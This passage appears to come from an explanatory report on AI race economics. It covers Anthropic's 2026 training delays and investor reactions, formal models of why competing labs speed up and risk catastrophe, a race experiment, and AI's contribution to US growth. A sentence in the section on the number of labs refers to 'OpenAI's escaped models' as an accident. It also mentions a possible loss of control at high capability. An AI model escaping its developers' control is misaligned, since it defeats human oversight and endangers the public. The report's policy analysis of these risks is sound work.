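Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" amount of time, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. They and Amodei can both be right, because six weeks is a long time to hold up a training run, but Anthropic's researchers can use it to run experiments and improve existing models, then start the run with better methods.

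The waiting period has a larger modelled effect, provided the lab keeps it up throughout takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland gives the delay to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Length of wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
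| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. A wait can delay a lab by more than its own length because each model helps to build the next, so the lost time adds up.

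These figures measure delays to AI's abilities and don't directly measure lost sales, but they show roughly how much of its lead a lab would lose if its rivals did not slow down too. For a lab three months ahead, two or three days would hardly matter, but four weeks would use up almost a third of the lead. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, so it can stop if it loses too much by waiting.

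### What investors made of the delay

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the news of 30 November, according to AP. The gain added $190 billion to the company's market value and took it to $1.42 trillion, 정 (2026) reports in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. Some reports gave a rise of about 8%, which was roughly right for part of the day. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened and were later up 8.85%, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026).

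One explanation in the Korean report is that investors trusted the company more because of its safety measures. But they had plenty of other reasons to buy that day:

- Rumours were circulating that Anthropic's revenue had grown faster than expected in November.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Some experts doubted the more alarming versions of this story, but investors may have taken it as a sign of a very capable model.
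- Technology shares were recovering from a bad month. Alphabet rose 7.4%.
- Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters.

The shares were also volatile. They had fallen by more than 10% on their second day of trading, as Dina reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). They gained 10.98% on the last trading day before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

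Movements of that size would hide a small cost. Investors who wanted a 10% annual return and expected all of Anthropic's growth to arrive six weeks late would pay about 1.1% (roughly $13 billion) less for the company. The shares could have lost that much because of the delay and still risen by 15.9% for other reasons. The reaction is evidence against the idea that investors punish any sign of restraint, since fear of lasting damage should have caused a much larger fall.

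Investors might feel differently about a long delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The State of AI notes that a prospectus's statements about risk carry legal liability. That gives a company good reason to mention any serious threat to its business, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is to lose.

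If investors did turn against a slowdown, they would have trouble stopping it. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep most of the control over Anthropic through a special class of share. Unhappy shareholders could sell, which would make raising money more expensive for the company and lower the value of employees' shares. The loss to employees could be serious, because a researcher whose shares have halved in value is easier for a rival to hire.

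### Researchers and the "race to the top"

Amodei argues that a reputation for safety helps a lab recruit. In his "race to the top" theory, a lab adopts a responsible practice, and a few candidates choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks each of them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many came for reasons like this.

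If he is right, a lab that slows down might gain some researchers as well as lose some. But he is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and he doesn't say how many people came for safety reasons or which practices rivals copied. The other evidence on researchers is mostly anecdotal too. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned the same year. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards self-improving AI.

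These cases support part of Amodei's theory, since safety clearly attracted some of these people. They also show that a lab can lose staff by going too fast, but they can't show how many others would leave a lab that slowed down. Many researchers want to work on the most capable models with enough compute for their experiments, and a lab in a long pause could offer them less of that work. Moving model builders to safety, as Anthropic is doing, may keep some of them interested, but others will prefer to do their old job elsewhere.

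Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers, saying that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs. Ramp's economist discusses business purchases mainly in terms of price, performance and reliability. Safety may matter more to a bank or a hospital than to the average company, and an outage or a leak would be bad for any of them. But there is little evidence that many businesses would accept a noticeably worse model because its developer had been more careful.

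### Influence over rules and norms

Anthropic has long given influence as a reason to stay at the frontier. In a statement quoted in Lawfare, the company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for labs focused on safety to be among the leaders than to leave the field to others. On this view, a lab that falls behind loses some of its ability to set an example, and less careful people build the models that matter most.

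Amodei acknowledges that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the race still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which means slowing down would reduce a lab's influence without ending it. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

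His best recent example is the embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September and has since begun working with them, and a White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic may have helped to bring that about, although the order of events doesn't prove it. Admitting evaluators also delays research little, if at all, so the example is better evidence that others copy easy safety measures than that they would copy a costly slowdown.

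The events of June also cast some doubt on how much influence a lab gains by being ahead. Having the most capable model didn't protect Anthropic from the government, and probably made it a more obvious target, since officials had less reason to worry about weaker models.

If a lab must stay near the front to have influence, it can never slow down by more than its lead, however dangerous the work becomes. Any lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals can also make the same argument, and if several believe this, each has a reason to keep up with the others.

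### Why short delays reveal little about a long halt

Nobody has yet tested what a lab loses by pausing long enough to fall behind. The 2026 delays were two to about six weeks long, and the longest had barely begun by early December. Critics can fairly reply that a lab may easily survive delays this short and still be ruined by a year-long halt, because the losses probably do not grow in proportion to the length of the delay.

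Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops all frontier research, while the rival continues at the same speed. The lab's customers stay until the rival has a better model, then leave at the rate OpenAI lost business customers in April, about 8.2% of those remaining each month.

| Length of halt | Customers lost with a three-month lead | Customers lost with no lead |
|---|---|---|
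| 6 weeks | none | 11% |
| 6 months | 23% | 40% |
| 12 months | 54% | 64% |

If the leading lab slowed down for six weeks as a test, it would see no loss, but extrapolating from that result would badly underestimate the loss from a year-long slowdown. A lab with no lead would start losing customers immediately, so the same restraint could barely affect one company and seriously hurt another.

The true numbers could be worse or better. OpenAI won back customers after April partly because it had new models to sell, which a halted lab would not have. Its losses might therefore speed up as its models fell further behind, while it kept paying for compute. But a lab that only slowed its pace would keep improving its models, and customers who mainly wanted a cheap and reliable product might never leave.

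Short delays are still useful for finding out how restraint works in practice. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly for this reason. A lab that tries a short delay has to decide which models count as new and which uses count as research, and it would need to settle both questions before following a 90-day rule.

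## Why competing labs move faster than they would jointly choose

In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab races even though all of them would do better by slowing down together. Economists have tried to work out how much faster competing labs go than they would jointly choose, and which incentives explain the difference.

### From patent races to dangerous races

The oldest models of this kind are about patents. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each pay for research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If another firm joins, each firm spends less, but the discovery still comes sooner.

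The firms also spend more than would maximise their combined profit. When one firm speeds up, it gains partly by taking some of its rivals' chance of winning, which does not benefit the group. In a patent race, this contest effect mostly wastes money.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race that can end in disaster. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest score for skill minus care wins, and the less careful the winner was, the more likely a disaster is. Suppose skill and care count about equally, nobody knows how skilled any team is, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, they take full precautions and the chance falls to zero.

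In this race, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams can see each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But partial knowledge may be more dangerous than full knowledge. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu found that races are usually safer when competitors know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

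### The value of one more month

These models explain why competitors cut corners, but they don't show how much time a race saves. Gan (2026) calculates this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for three equal labs during takeoff, the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps that share constant throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs choose. At a capability research share of 50%, takeoff lasts 18 months.

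The danger comes both from having a capable model in use and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both risks. A month of it lowers the hazard at every later stage by about 8%, and a year lowers it by about 64%. Slowing down therefore lets the labs learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also increases the time they are exposed to the danger at each level.

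Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so the 75% probability that Gan assumes at full speed corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. It equals *H*′(*x*)/*τ*(*x*), where *x* is the research share, *H*′(*x*) is the rate at which cumulative hazard rises with *x*, and *τ*(*x*) is the rate at which raising *x* saves months.

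At a research share of 50%, *V* is about 8.3% a month. The extra safety knowledge lowers the total by 10.8% and the longer exposure adds back 2.6%; these figures are rounded. If all three labs took one more month, cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. In the main version of the model, each further month is worth less than the one before.

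### What the month costs

Each lab wants to survive, to finish soon and to win. Its payoff is its chance of survival, times a discount for the wait, times (*B* + Π*p*). *B* is what a surviving lab is worth even if it loses, Π is the prize and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it. Gan sets the prize at three times *B*, so with three labs the prize's share of the industry's total value, *π*, is 0.5.

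Under a common rule, every lab finishes a month later and nobody's chance of winning changes. The month costs the labs only the discount rate, *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. They gain from the delay as long as *V* is above *r*, so the rule that is best for them jointly slows them until

*V* = *r*.

A lab deciding alone gains less from a month's delay. If there are *N* labs, each accounts for one *N*th of the hazard, so its delay lowers the total by only *V*/*N*. It still loses *r*, and it also falls behind its rivals. Gan measures the value of a head start by *κ*, where each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. With *κ* at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of the prize.

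If the three labs are level, a month's delay takes about 1.7 percentage points off a lab's one-in-three chance. Since the prize is worth 3*B*, that costs the lab 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of the 2*B* it expects if it survives. In symbols, the loss is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. The lab stops slowing when *V*/*N* equals *r* plus this loss. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing lab would therefore refuse a month of delay that cut cumulative hazard by 5%, although under a common rule the labs would accept a month of delay that cut it by 0.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest effect for 7.5.

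### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table gives the outcomes for three labs. In the second row, speed does not affect who wins the prize, so there is no contest effect.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, no contest effect | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
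| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% would eventually allow substantial research, because the labs' compute would grow about 2,900-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of it would be more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the start. Someone would have to pay for almost six years of that growth while frontier models improved slowly. Gan assumes the money would be available, but real investors are paying for fast progress.

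The 69-month result also assumes that labs are patient. Its rate of 0.25% a month is about 3% a year, and investors in a risky company usually want more. At 9% a year, a common rule would stop where *V* is 0.75%, the same point at which labs without a contest effect stop in the table. The result would be 55 months and a 12% chance of catastrophe, which is still far from the outcome of the race.

The contest effect's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest effect first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, and making each lab count all the hazard it creates then lowers it to 6%. In this order, the contest effect explains 91% of the gap. In the opposite order, making labs count their full hazard lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest effect then lowers it to 6%. The contest effect then explains only 39% of the gap, and the average of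 the two orders is 65%. The shares differ because the causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard it creates will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

### Publication, safety spending and restraint by one lab

Complete openness would slow Gan's labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab published each capability finding at once, no lab could get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab would have to weigh the time saved against the extra hazard from the whole industry. In practice, publication would be much less effective. A lag of a few months would restore part of the head start, labs could keep their best findings secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

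Requiring more safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe only partly, because labs can still race. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would put all the remaining 75% into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Making safety research more productive would lead labs to speed up. If each month of it taught them 25% more, the probability would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

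Gan also works out what happens if one lab commits to a lower research share and its two rivals then choose their best responses. The last column below comes from putting the resulting finishing dates into the contest formula.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, same rule for all | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
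| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

Restraint by one lab alone achieves 27% to 30% of what the same rule would achieve if it covered every lab. Its rivals also slow down a little, because their better chance of winning leaves them less to gain from extra speed. If the prize were smaller, though, a little restraint by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

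The payoffs are more lopsided than the risks. Under Gan's formula, a lab that alone cuts its research share to 5% lowers its own payoff by about 3% and raises each rival's by more than half. If all three labs made the same cut, each lab's payoff would more than double. So a lab that refuses to slow down alone may sincerely want a rule that slows every lab.

### Where the calibration fails

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements about a scenario in a worked example by the AI Futures Project. So is the effect of a safety programme, which Gan uses to set how quickly safety research produces results. Gan also assumes the discount rate, the size of the prize and the racing share of 50%, then chooses *κ* so that the labs race at that share.

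That last step limits the model's value as evidence for the contest effect. Gan starts from labs that race at 50%, finds that discounting and the hazard externality justify only 0.75% of the 8.3% a month, and attributes the rest to the contest. Real labs might be moving fast because they think the danger is small, or because they want the revenue from each new model, which the payoff formula leaves out. The result also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and a head start had the same effect on the odds, the labs would race at 8% and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. A lead is worth less if rivals can soon reverse it, so OpenAI's quick recovery of business customers after April 2026 is a reason to take the smaller prize seriously.

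The results also depend on how dangerous a fast takeoff is. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 4%. The value of a month at the racing share is then only 1.7%, and the contest effect accounts for 44% of the gap on average.

The calibration fails if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%. At a 10% risk, *V* at the racing share is 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% that labs would demand even with no contest. Labs would therefore go faster than 50% anyway, and the contest effect would not be needed to explain their speed. If the risk were below about 4%, even a jointly chosen rule would not hold the labs to 50%, so they would have little reason to coordinate. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of a catastrophe, according to Gan, although those estimates are not specifically about a fast takeoff.

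The calibration also fails if takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous and no value of *κ* makes labs settle at 50%. The case for a common rule still holds. If *κ* stays at 0.075 and takeoff at the 50% share would last nine months, the labs race at 95% and run a 77% risk, compared with 10% under a common rule.

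### Racing at an expected loss

In Gan's model, a lab's own speed adds to the danger, so greater danger gives the lab some reason to slow down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. They find that firms keep racing even when their number passes a critical size and the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative.

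According to Dziuda, a firm that stays out of the race suffers from a catastrophe just as much as one that takes part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). UChicago Harris is the policy school where two of the three economists work.

In an invented example, winning the race to AGI is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −4 for every firm, and building AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, and would not start. If a rival is going ahead regardless, the firm expects −1.2 if it stays out and −0.85 if it joins, since joining gives it an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. So it joins, and would do so even if that raised the risk from 30% to 37%. Both firms would be better off if neither had started.

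If joining the race doesn't change the risk at all, the cost of the catastrophe doesn't affect a firm's decision. The firm loses 1.2 on average whether or not it joins, and joining adds 0.35, so it would still join if the catastrophe were ten times as bad. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect, and finds that raising the cost of a shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms race at an expected loss. Liability does affect the decision if only the firm that caused the harm has to pay, because a firm can avoid that cost by staying out.

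Much therefore depends on whether a lab believes that its rivals will carry on regardless and that its own work adds little danger. Both beliefs are convenient for a lab that wants to continue. A frontier lab will find the second belief hard to defend if, as Amodei acknowledges, being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Releasing a model too early

Competition can also rush the release of a finished model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI system that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its system immediately, or test it privately and release it one period later. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives.

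Suppose that testing would reveal any fault, and that a safe product sold to the whole market earns 1 unit of profit per period. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a firm that sells an unsafe product to the whole market owes 4.5 units in damages. Releasing now loses 0.1 units on average, so two firms acting together would wait and test. Because the two systems are built in similar ways, there is a 72% chance that both products are safe. If a firm that releases first would keep 75% of the market in that case instead of 50%, releasing first gains it 0.72 × 0.25, or 0.18 units. This gain exceeds the 0.1 loss, so both firms release early and end up worse off than if they had waited.

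With a first-mover share of 60%, the gain from releasing early is only 0.072, and a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. But if the rival releases early, a firm that does the same takes on only its share of the early losses, 0.05, and keeps 0.072 that it would otherwise lose. This is an assurance game, and Choi and colleagues attribute the outcome in which both firms release early to fear of missing out.

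Competition can also make firms too slow. When private testing is unreliable and the two firms' systems have the same faults, the first release shows everyone whether the technology is safe. Each firm would like the other to take that risk, so both may wait even when they would jointly do better to go ahead. Learning from a release works best when a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing the product, as the model assumes, and doesn't help with a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

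### Whether fewer labs would be safer

Models give conflicting results on whether merging labs would reduce the danger caused by competition. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) concludes that danger is greatest with two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. But Polborn's 2026 paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that more firms mean more danger.

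| Model | Effect of more competitors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loury | Earlier discovery | Total effort grows although each firm does less |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more danger | Each team cuts precautions to keep up |
| Gan | More danger | Each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard it creates |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More danger | Firms move a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed |
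| Polborn | Less danger beyond two | One firm's recklessness is less likely to decide who wins |

Gan and Polborn differ mainly because they think danger arises in different ways. In Gan's model, every lab adds its own share. A month's delay lowers a lab's payoff by between 2.5% and 2.8%, whether it has one, two or three rivals. But the share of the hazard that the lab takes into account falls from a half with one rival to a third with two and a quarter with three. The lab therefore stops slowing down when a month's delay is worth 5.0%, 8.3% and 10.6% respectively, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%.

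These figures hold the industry's total hazard at a given research share constant regardless of the number of labs, so each lab contributes less as their number grows. If each lab's own hazard at that share stays constant instead, labs may slow down as rivals join. The total hazard still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because there are more labs.

In Polborn's model, a catastrophe happens if any firm crosses an unknown threshold, so the danger depends only on the most reckless firm. When all firms are equally careful and one loosens its restrictions, that firm causes the whole increase in danger and bears the full risk to itself, however many rivals it has. Its gain from loosening them is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of firms. This falls from 0.25 with two firms to 0.22 with three and 0.19 with four, so two firms are the worst case if the prize is small compared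 with the harm. Being more careful than the most reckless firm adds no safety, so in equilibrium every firm copies the one that most wants to win.

Some dangers from AI grow with the number of labs. Accidents such as OpenAI's escaped models can happen at any lab, so more labs mean more chances for one. Other dangers, such as a loss of control that occurs only above some level of capability, depend more on whichever lab goes furthest. Merging five labs into two would therefore help with accidents, but might make the race to the highest capability more reckless. The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of firms. Dziuda says that with few competitors, giving each firm more to spend can improve safety, because the firm can pay for both safety and speed.

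Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to their rule that adding teams raises the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own skill, the skilled teams take full precautions and only the weak ones cut corners. If skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. In one such case, with moderate enmity between teams, their formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

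### How people behave in a simple race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people actually choose. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and usually paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

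Whoever was ahead at the end won a £2 prize, many times what a player could earn in a single round. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

The results supported neither of the two main predictions registered in advance. Players with a maximum risk of 60% and players with a maximum risk of 90% both chose unsafe development about 56% of the time, and their attitude to risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

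The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. This may be partly because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allows for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, which could plausibly be due to chance.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out how each player began. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were slightly more likely to make another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions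 had failed, so someone should test them again with new participants.

The experiment still suggests that formal models, which assume careful calculation, may underestimate the speed of a real race. With a 90% maximum risk, two players who were always unsafe could expect to earn less than an eighth as much as two who were always safe, yet people chose the unsafe option more than half the time. They may have misunderstood the odds, enjoyed competing or wanted the prize more than the points, and any of these could also speed up a real race.

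Companies differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less careful. A lab has boards, safety staff and months to decide, but it also has billions of dollars at stake instead of a few pounds, and investors who may punish it for losing. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which should have made players more careful than labs that share the danger with everyone. Labs also usually can't see how careful their rivals are. If they do copy each other's last move, they will often be reacting to a guess, and a lab that wrongly believes its rivals are cutting corners may start doing the same.

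## Why governments count frontier AI as economic strength

A government could impose the same rule on every lab in its territory, but the US and Chinese governments have mostly tried to help their AI companies grow. They expect frontier AI to bring their countries income and power, so they see a lab's lead as partly their own.

### How a country can gain from AI

The largest gain a country can hope for from AI is higher productivity, meaning more output per hour of work. A country can get this by using AI well, even if foreign labs build the models.

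Profits and taxes depend much more on where the labs are. A lab's home country can tax the company, its staff and many of its shareholders. The lab may also earn money abroad, though these earnings still look small in the trade figures. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) puts US exports of computer services, which include foreign subscriptions to AI, at about $22 billion a year and imports at $19 billion. The US runs a trade deficit of more than $40 billion a month in computers and chips.

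A country that controls something others need can threaten to withhold it. The US government has long done this with advanced chips, and its June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models showed that it can cut off foreigners' access to models too. Governments also want the best models for military use, and they would still have that reason if the labs never made a profit.

The evidence is weakest for productivity, where the gains could be largest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall US productivity appears small so far. Productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another Fed staff paper, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note that experiments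 consistently find gains on individual tasks. But a programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make the whole firm 10% more productive if the delays are elsewhere.

Economists disagree about whether any gain is visible yet. 冯 (2026) interviewed two of them in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Jason Furman of Harvard, a former White House adviser, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and expects annual growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no "AI miracle" and calculates that in 2026 the same workers and equipment produced less than before.

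If Furman's forecast is right, output per hour will be about 10% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Most national AI strategies aim for this gain, which is many times larger than what building data centres has added so far.

### How much the boom has added to US growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. If a company in Texas spends $100 million on servers and $90 million of that pays for imported equipment, statisticians add $100 million as investment and subtract $90 million as imports, so the purchase adds $10 million to GDP. Estimates that skip the subtraction greatly overstate AI's contribution to growth.

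Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, shows how much estimates of AI's contribution to US growth depend on the method. On the broadest measure, technology investment accounted for 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting a narrower set of computers and software lowers the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36%. Some of that spending would have happened without AI, so Knightley estimates that AI accounted for about a third of growth.

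Soto and colleagues' method gives a similar share for the first quarter of 2026. *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI-related spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of that quarter's 2.1% growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, on the economics blog Econbrowser, gives 0.63 points of 1.6% growth, probably based on an earlier release of the official data.

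In the third quarter, imports offset most of AI investment's contribution to US GDP growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment and AI imports were about equal. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that the imports reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points, partly because buyers rushed to import equipment before a new tariff took effect. The chief economist of Goldman Sachs had already put AI investment's contribution for the whole of 2025 at "basically zero", according to TechRadar.

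All these figures describe AI's share of recorded growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) instead used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate how different the economy would be without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Assuming that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, Furman estimated that GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been otherwise.

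Over more than two years, that is little more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Furman's figure is lower than the others partly because it leaves out software. The model also accounts for interest rates, which rise when demand exceeds what the economy can produce, discouraging other investment. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% in a year, which fits that explanation. Furman's approach is more useful for a government that wants to know what the boom is worth, because the workers and money would otherwise have been used for something else.

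Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the construction. Furman estimates that together they have raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. People who feel richer spend more, and *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that household shareholdings rose from $63 trillion to a record $74 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The richest 1% of Americans hold about half of all shares, and the poorest half hold less than 1%.

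Economists disagree about how much more people spend when their shares gain value. *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) gives the conventional estimate as about 3 cents a year for each extra dollar of shares, and reports Furman's argument that it has been nearer 1 cent since the pandemic. On those figures, a gain of $11 trillion adds $110 billion to $330 billion a year to spending, or roughly 0.3% to 1% of GDP. A French central bank study cited in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) used 2.7 cents and concluded that share gains produced about half of the growth in US consumption in 2025.

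Baker calculates that a 30% fall in the stock market would cut consumption by more than 2% of GDP if people spend 3 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. That would probably be enough for a recession once AI investment fell too. In Furman's model, growth is about half a percentage point lower in the first year if the whole boom unwinds, which is far short of a recession. A finance minister unsure which estimate is right has good reason to worry about anything that might frighten investors.

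Outside the US, countries gain mainly by making AI hardware. The consultancy Capital Economics, in *AI now a key driver of growth*, attributes more than half of China's growth in the second quarter of 2026 directly or indirectly to AI, though it says it is difficult to be precise. It also names South Korea and Taiwan among the winners, though neither leads in frontier models. Britain and the eurozone gained only 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP from AI over a year.

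### How a small subsidy can move a large profit

Governments have an older argument for backing a national champion. In the early 1980s, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government can sometimes make its country richer by helping a domestic firm take profits from a foreign one. They called this strategic trade policy. The argument applies where a few large firms dominate a world market and earn more than an ordinary return.

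Krugman (1987) explained the idea in *Is Free Trade Passé?* with an invented example. Boeing and Airbus can each build a new aircraft, but the market is only big enough for one of them to make money. All the buyers are in other countries. Boeing's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

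Boeing has a head start and commits itself first. Airbus would lose 5 by following, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

Now Europe promises, before Boeing has committed itself, to pay Airbus 10 if it produces.

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | −5, 5 | 100, 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | 0, 110 | 0, 0 |

Airbus will now produce no matter what Boeing does. Boeing knows this and would lose 5 by competing, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, but European taxpayers paid 10 of that, so Europe is 100 better off at America's expense.

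The subsidy works only if America does nothing. If America also pays Boeing 10, both firms build the aircraft and earn 5 each. Each government has spent 10, so each country is 5 worse off than if neither firm had built it.

Spencer and Brander (2008), in *Strategic Trade Policy*, give a second example, in which both firms are profitable from the start. Without subsidies, each country gets 25. A country that subsidises alone gets 35 and leaves the other with 5. If both subsidise, each gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma between governments, with the same structure as the one between labs. Spencer and Brander recommend a trade agreement that stops both from subsidising.

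### Whether AI is like aircraft

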